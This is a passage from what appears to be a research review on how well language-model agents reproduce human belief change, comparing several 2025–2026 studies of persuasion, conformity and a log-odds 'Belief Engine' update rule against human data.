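An agent can revise its beliefs sensibly but differently from people. Whether that is a fault depends on the agent's job. If a city simulates residents to see how they would react to a security camera scheme, the agents need to copy the residents, including their stubbornness and mistakes. If most residents would keep their opinion after reading the council's burglary figures, most of the agents should too, even if updating by Bayes' rule would change every agent's opinion.

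An agent that diagnoses why a camera has stopped recording should be judged by whether its beliefs match the fault an engineer finds on opening the camera. It has no reason to revise its beliefs the way people do. People often neglect base rates, and an agent that did the same would suspect rare faults too often.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) suggest that agents that do not accurately simulate the public could still help planners who only want to know which arguments are likely to come up. However, they had no way to check whether the agents' arguments reflect real people's perspectives.

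### One update, person by person

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, by Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, compares individual people with agents built to match them. The researchers recruited 391 people, representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), read three Reddit comments about it, rated the statement again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Everyone did this for three topics (universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs), which gave 1,173 updates.

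Six models then simulated every update. Each model received the person's starting rating, personal details and the same three comments, and predicted the second rating and the ranking.

| Model | Average difference (person minus model) | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.06 | 0.74 |
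| GPT-5-Mini | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama had a statistically significant bias in one direction. GPT-5.2's bias would also have been significant without the stricter threshold used to account for running six tests.

A model can be unbiased on average and still inaccurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one resident ends at +2 and another at −2, a model that predicts 0 for both has zero average bias but is wrong by 2 points each time. In the real data, GPT-5-Mini has the smallest bias of the six models but the second-largest errors.

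Errors can also cancel between groups. Half the participants saw each statement in a negated form. Among Gemini's agents, average support for a basic income fell by 0.54 when the statement was in favour of it and by only 0.05 when the statement was against it. People's support fell by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively. The agents' support fell too far in one group and not far enough in the other, so averaging over both groups hides part of the error.

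Pohl and colleagues rank the models against one another. A harder test would be whether a model beats a program that just repeats the person's starting rating. That program's average error equals the average amount by which people changed their ratings, which is small when most people keep their starting rating.

### Smaller, more frequent changes

The models changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by smaller amounts. They also mostly overused the neutral answer and gave too few strong ones. A town of such agents would have too many residents who shift slightly towards the middle and too few who either ignore an argument or are persuaded by it.

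None of the models accurately predicted which comments a person would find convincing. The average rank correlation between a model's ranking and the person's ranged from −0.04 to +0.02. People disagreed considerably with one another, so even a program that reproduced the average person's ranking would have matched individuals poorly. But correlations this close to zero suggest that the models also missed the preferences people shared.

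Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found much the same with a different method. They used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one not, and had eight models play the original poster and judge each reply separately. The models were right between 54% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and GPT-5.5 did best. The human labels are imperfect, since a reply that persuaded someone only after further discussion could count as a failure, and the models knew nothing about the posters beyond their posts.

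Both people and models favoured longer replies and replies with links. But people responded more to replies that brought in new material, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models' judgements matched one another considerably more than they matched people's, so averaging several models' judgements is unlikely to remove this difference.

Chen and colleagues also asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, and all eight then predicted fewer changes of mind. Before that, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had wrongly counted a reply as persuasive in 37.6% of its judgements and missed a persuasive one in 8.0%. As an observer, it made the first error in 8.6% and the second in 38.2%. If a designer lets a language model decide when an agent changes its mind, the wording of the prompt may therefore determine how easily the agent is persuaded.

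### When the model has to guess the starting view

Pohl and colleagues also withheld the starting ratings, so the models had to infer them from the other information about each person, then update those guesses after reading the comments. All six models got the distribution of starting views wrong, mostly by producing too few strong opinions. Their second ratings all showed a significant bias, including those from the five models that had shown none before.

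The personas added little even when the models knew the starting view. Removing the demographic details, the personality scores, or both had no consistent effect on the bias in the three models tested this way. This fits the human data, in which demographics and personality were barely related to how much people changed their views. The starting view, the topic and the person's familiarity with it mattered more.

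Most simulations run for many rounds, and each round starts from the beliefs the previous one produced. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may build up until the agents' beliefs no longer resemble anyone's, which they call "simulation drift". They tested only one round, so this is a plausible prediction rather than an observation.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, by Proma, Pate and colleagues, repeated an earlier human experiment using agents that were given only the demographic details and personality scores of 341 of its participants. The agents rated a statement about immigration or oil and fuel from 0 to 4, saw other people's ratings and reasons, and rated it again. Across 1,023 cases for each of 12 open models, the highest correlation between a model's first ratings and those of the matching participants was 0.31.

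One likely reason is that the models knew more than the people did. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and models that reason before answering gave an average first rating of 1.45, compared with 2.25 for people. Proma and colleagues suggest that these models may have been better at spotting the false statements. This ability would be useful in a fact-checker, but an agent playing a resident who believes a false claim has to believe it too.

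Newer models still have this problem. Jang and colleagues used six models, including GPT-6-sol, to re-run a 2017 South Korean consultation on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, they created 498 agents from real respondents' survey records, including age, sex, province, occupation and party. Among real panel members who took a side, 57% began in favour of resuming, while the agents began anywhere from 29% to 89% in favour, depending on the model. After three days of deliberation, the real panel was 59% in favour, but all six groups of agents finished with a majority against. The agents' discussion was much more limited than the real event, which had expert presentations and moderators, but that can't explain why their starting views didn't match the panel's.

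### Do agents agree too much?

Proma and colleagues also report that models are more conformist than people. They correlated each change in rating with the gap between the first rating and the average of the ratings seen from others. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, clearly higher for eight, and at most 0.55.

The best human evidence on belief change in group conversation comes from *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 controversial topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Participants first rated their agreement privately from 1 to 6 and explained their answer. They then met each of the other three members in turn, writing a short public post and chatting in every round, and gave a final private rating. The dataset therefore includes what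 each person read between the two ratings.

Each person had a matching agent, which received that person's demographics, first opinion, explanation and first post. The agents then held the discussions themselves. The table shows how much the spread (standard deviation) of private opinions within a group changed. Fine-tuning here means further training the model on messages and opinions from other groups in the dataset.

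| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.10 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.34 | −0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.48 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −0.58 | −0.08 |

The agents' views converged much more than people's, which moved only slightly closer together. In one case, a person who was certain that mainstream news organisations do a bad job kept that view throughout, while the untrained Llama agent became certain that they do a good job. Fine-tuning also helped on topics the models hadn't trained on, though less for Qwen and Mistral. All three models are small. Llama's excess agreement was much weaker in its public posts than in its private ratings.

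Chuang and colleagues link the excess agreement to agents responding too strongly to their partners. Their evidence is a correlation between an agent's change in belief and its gap from its partners, which can't distinguish an agent influenced by its partners from one that drifts towards the middle of the scale on its own. Proma and colleagues' measure of conformity has the same weakness. If an agent starts at 6 and drifts towards the middle whatever its partners say, it will seem to be following them, because most of them will have started below 6.

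Jang and colleagues separated persuasion from instability by also running the same agents without letting them see one another's contributions. In simulated debates on Korean policy questions, between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides over three rounds. For five of the six models, the group's average final position was nearly the same whether or not agents could see one another's contributions. Asking agents for their opinions again, without any discussion, changed between 5% and 30% of answers. Much of the apparent persuasion in simulated debates may therefore be instability.

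A belief module might reduce this instability by supplying the agent's belief in every prompt. When Jang and colleagues restated an agent's starting position in a single line, far fewer agents changed sides. When Chuang and colleagues removed the first private opinion and first post from GPT-4o-mini's memory, the spread of private opinions fell by 0.59 instead of 0.32. These results support restating an agent's belief, but restating it doesn't make the agent change its mind for the reasons a person would.

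### The Belief Engine and 2,495 real discussions

None of those agents had a belief module. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues tested the Belief Engine's rule, which adds up arguments in log-odds, against real people's changes of mind in the *DEBATE* records. For each of 2,495 participants, they converted the first private rating into a starting stance, extracted the arguments from the messages the person received, and applied the rule to those arguments in order. They compared the result with the person's final rating. This tests the rule and the extraction of arguments but not the generator, because no agent wrote anything.

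In this test, the anchoring scales the person's starting opinion. The researchers chose values for the anchoring and the uptake using some discussion groups, then measured the error on others. On the scale from −1 to +1, they calculated the root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses more heavily than small ones.

| Participants | Number | Error if nobody changes | Error with the Belief Engine |
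|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,495 | 0.489 | 0.466 |
| Moved with the evidence | 542 | 0.718 | 0.395 |
| Moved against the evidence | 400 | 0.737 | 0.662 |
| Didn't move | 1,379 | 0.000 | 0.006 |

Only the first row is a fair test of prediction, and it shows an improvement of about 5%. Some of that improvement may not come from the arguments. The best settings for the whole population combined low uptake with moderate anchoring. An anchoring below 1 moves every starting opinion towards neutral before any message arrives. With an anchoring of 0.6, for example, someone who "certainly agrees" would start at 0.72 instead of 0.91. If people with extreme first ratings tend to give milder second ones, this shift alone would reduce the error. Running the rule with the same anchoring and no arguments would show how much of the improvement comes from the arguments.

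A simpler formula suggests they provide little. It took the person's starting stance and added the balance of arguments for and against, multiplied by a weight fitted to the data. Its error was 0.488, almost the same as the error from assuming no change. The fitted weight was so small that ten extra full-strength arguments on one side would move the predicted stance by only about 0.09.

The second row looks far more impressive, but it is not a forecast, because the researchers put people in that group for having changed their opinions in the direction of the arguments they received. Anyone who knows that a person is in the group already knows that they moved, and which way. Each group also has its own uptake and anchoring, so the rule could use a high uptake for the people who turned out to be persuadable.

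A cruder prediction shows how much this knowledge is worth. People in the group moved by an average of 0.619. Suppose a program ignores every detail of the arguments except which side they favoured overall, and moves everyone in the group by 0.619 in that direction. Its root-mean-square error follows from the published figures:

$$\sqrt{0.718^2-0.619^2}\approx 0.36.$$

That is slightly better than the Belief Engine's 0.395. Most of the apparent success therefore comes from knowing who belongs in the group.

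Nobody knows before a discussion how a participant's belief will change. About 55% of participants didn't change their belief, 22% moved with the evidence, 16% moved against it, and 7% moved after weak or mixed evidence. Of those who moved after clear evidence, 58% moved in the direction it pointed. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues say that these groups help to interpret known outcomes but can't be used to choose an agent's settings in advance.

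### Starting beliefs or a better rule?

These results suggest that, for a short simulation, a designer should spend more effort on the starting beliefs than on the update rule. Predicting that everyone keeps their first opinion was nearly as accurate as using the Belief Engine, and models that looked unbiased when given real starting views failed without them. In Pohl and colleagues' study, a single survey question about the topic would have supplied the missing fact. An interview can add the person's reasons, but none of these studies tests whether knowing those reasons helps predict change.

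The longer a simulation runs, the more an agent's beliefs depend on the update rule rather than on its original opinion. Chuang and colleagues fitted a DeGroot averaging rule to their participants and found that it worked best when people kept about 92% of their own private opinion in each round. At that rate, 79% of the original opinion's weight remains after three rounds, but only 21% would remain after 20. Short human studies can't show whether real opinions wear away like this. People may move a little in the first half hour of discussion and then stop.

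The fitted rule also shows the trouble with modelling an average person. In the Belief Engine's replay, participants moved by 0.28 on average on the scale from −1 to +1. But more than half didn't move at all, and the rest moved by about 0.63 on average, so a rule that moves everyone by 0.28 would be wrong about nearly all of them. Averaging also pulls opinions together by design, whereas real people sometimes move apart. Although Chuang and colleagues had fitted their averaging rule to individuals, it reduced the spread of public opinions within groups by 0.37, compared with 0.08 for people.

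A module can easily give each agent its own settings. Akbar and colleagues assigned different levels of stubbornness in their belief layer and could recover the order of the levels from how the agents' beliefs moved. They had no way to know which level suits which person, and they state that their simulations don't predict human opinion change. SCIOMIND sets the strength of an agent's anchor from its personality scores, but personality hardly predicted belief change among Pohl and colleagues' participants. Their questionnaire had only ten items, so a longer one might predict it better.

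Measuring a person's opinion only before and after a discussion isn't enough to determine their uptake and anchoring. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues replayed the arguments in 2,441 records with different combinations of the two settings. In 39% of the records, they found two very different combinations that ended at the same stance. In most of those pairs, the stances had differed by at least 0.2 along the way. Asking people for their opinion after each message would therefore help to distinguish such combinations, although repeated questions might make people more consistent.

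Even a correct level of openness would not capture which arguments a person is open to. In the Belief Engine, an argument has the same strength for every listener, and uptake scales all later arguments equally. A resident who cares about who sees the footage and a neighbour who cares about burglary would therefore respond identically to a leaflet on data storage if they had the same uptake. A causal belief graph could give them different responses, because the leaflet is relevant to a concept in only one of their graphs. Researchers could test this by interviewing people, building their graphs, and checking whether the graphs predict which comments each person finds convincing. All six of Pohl and colleagues' models failed at that prediction task.
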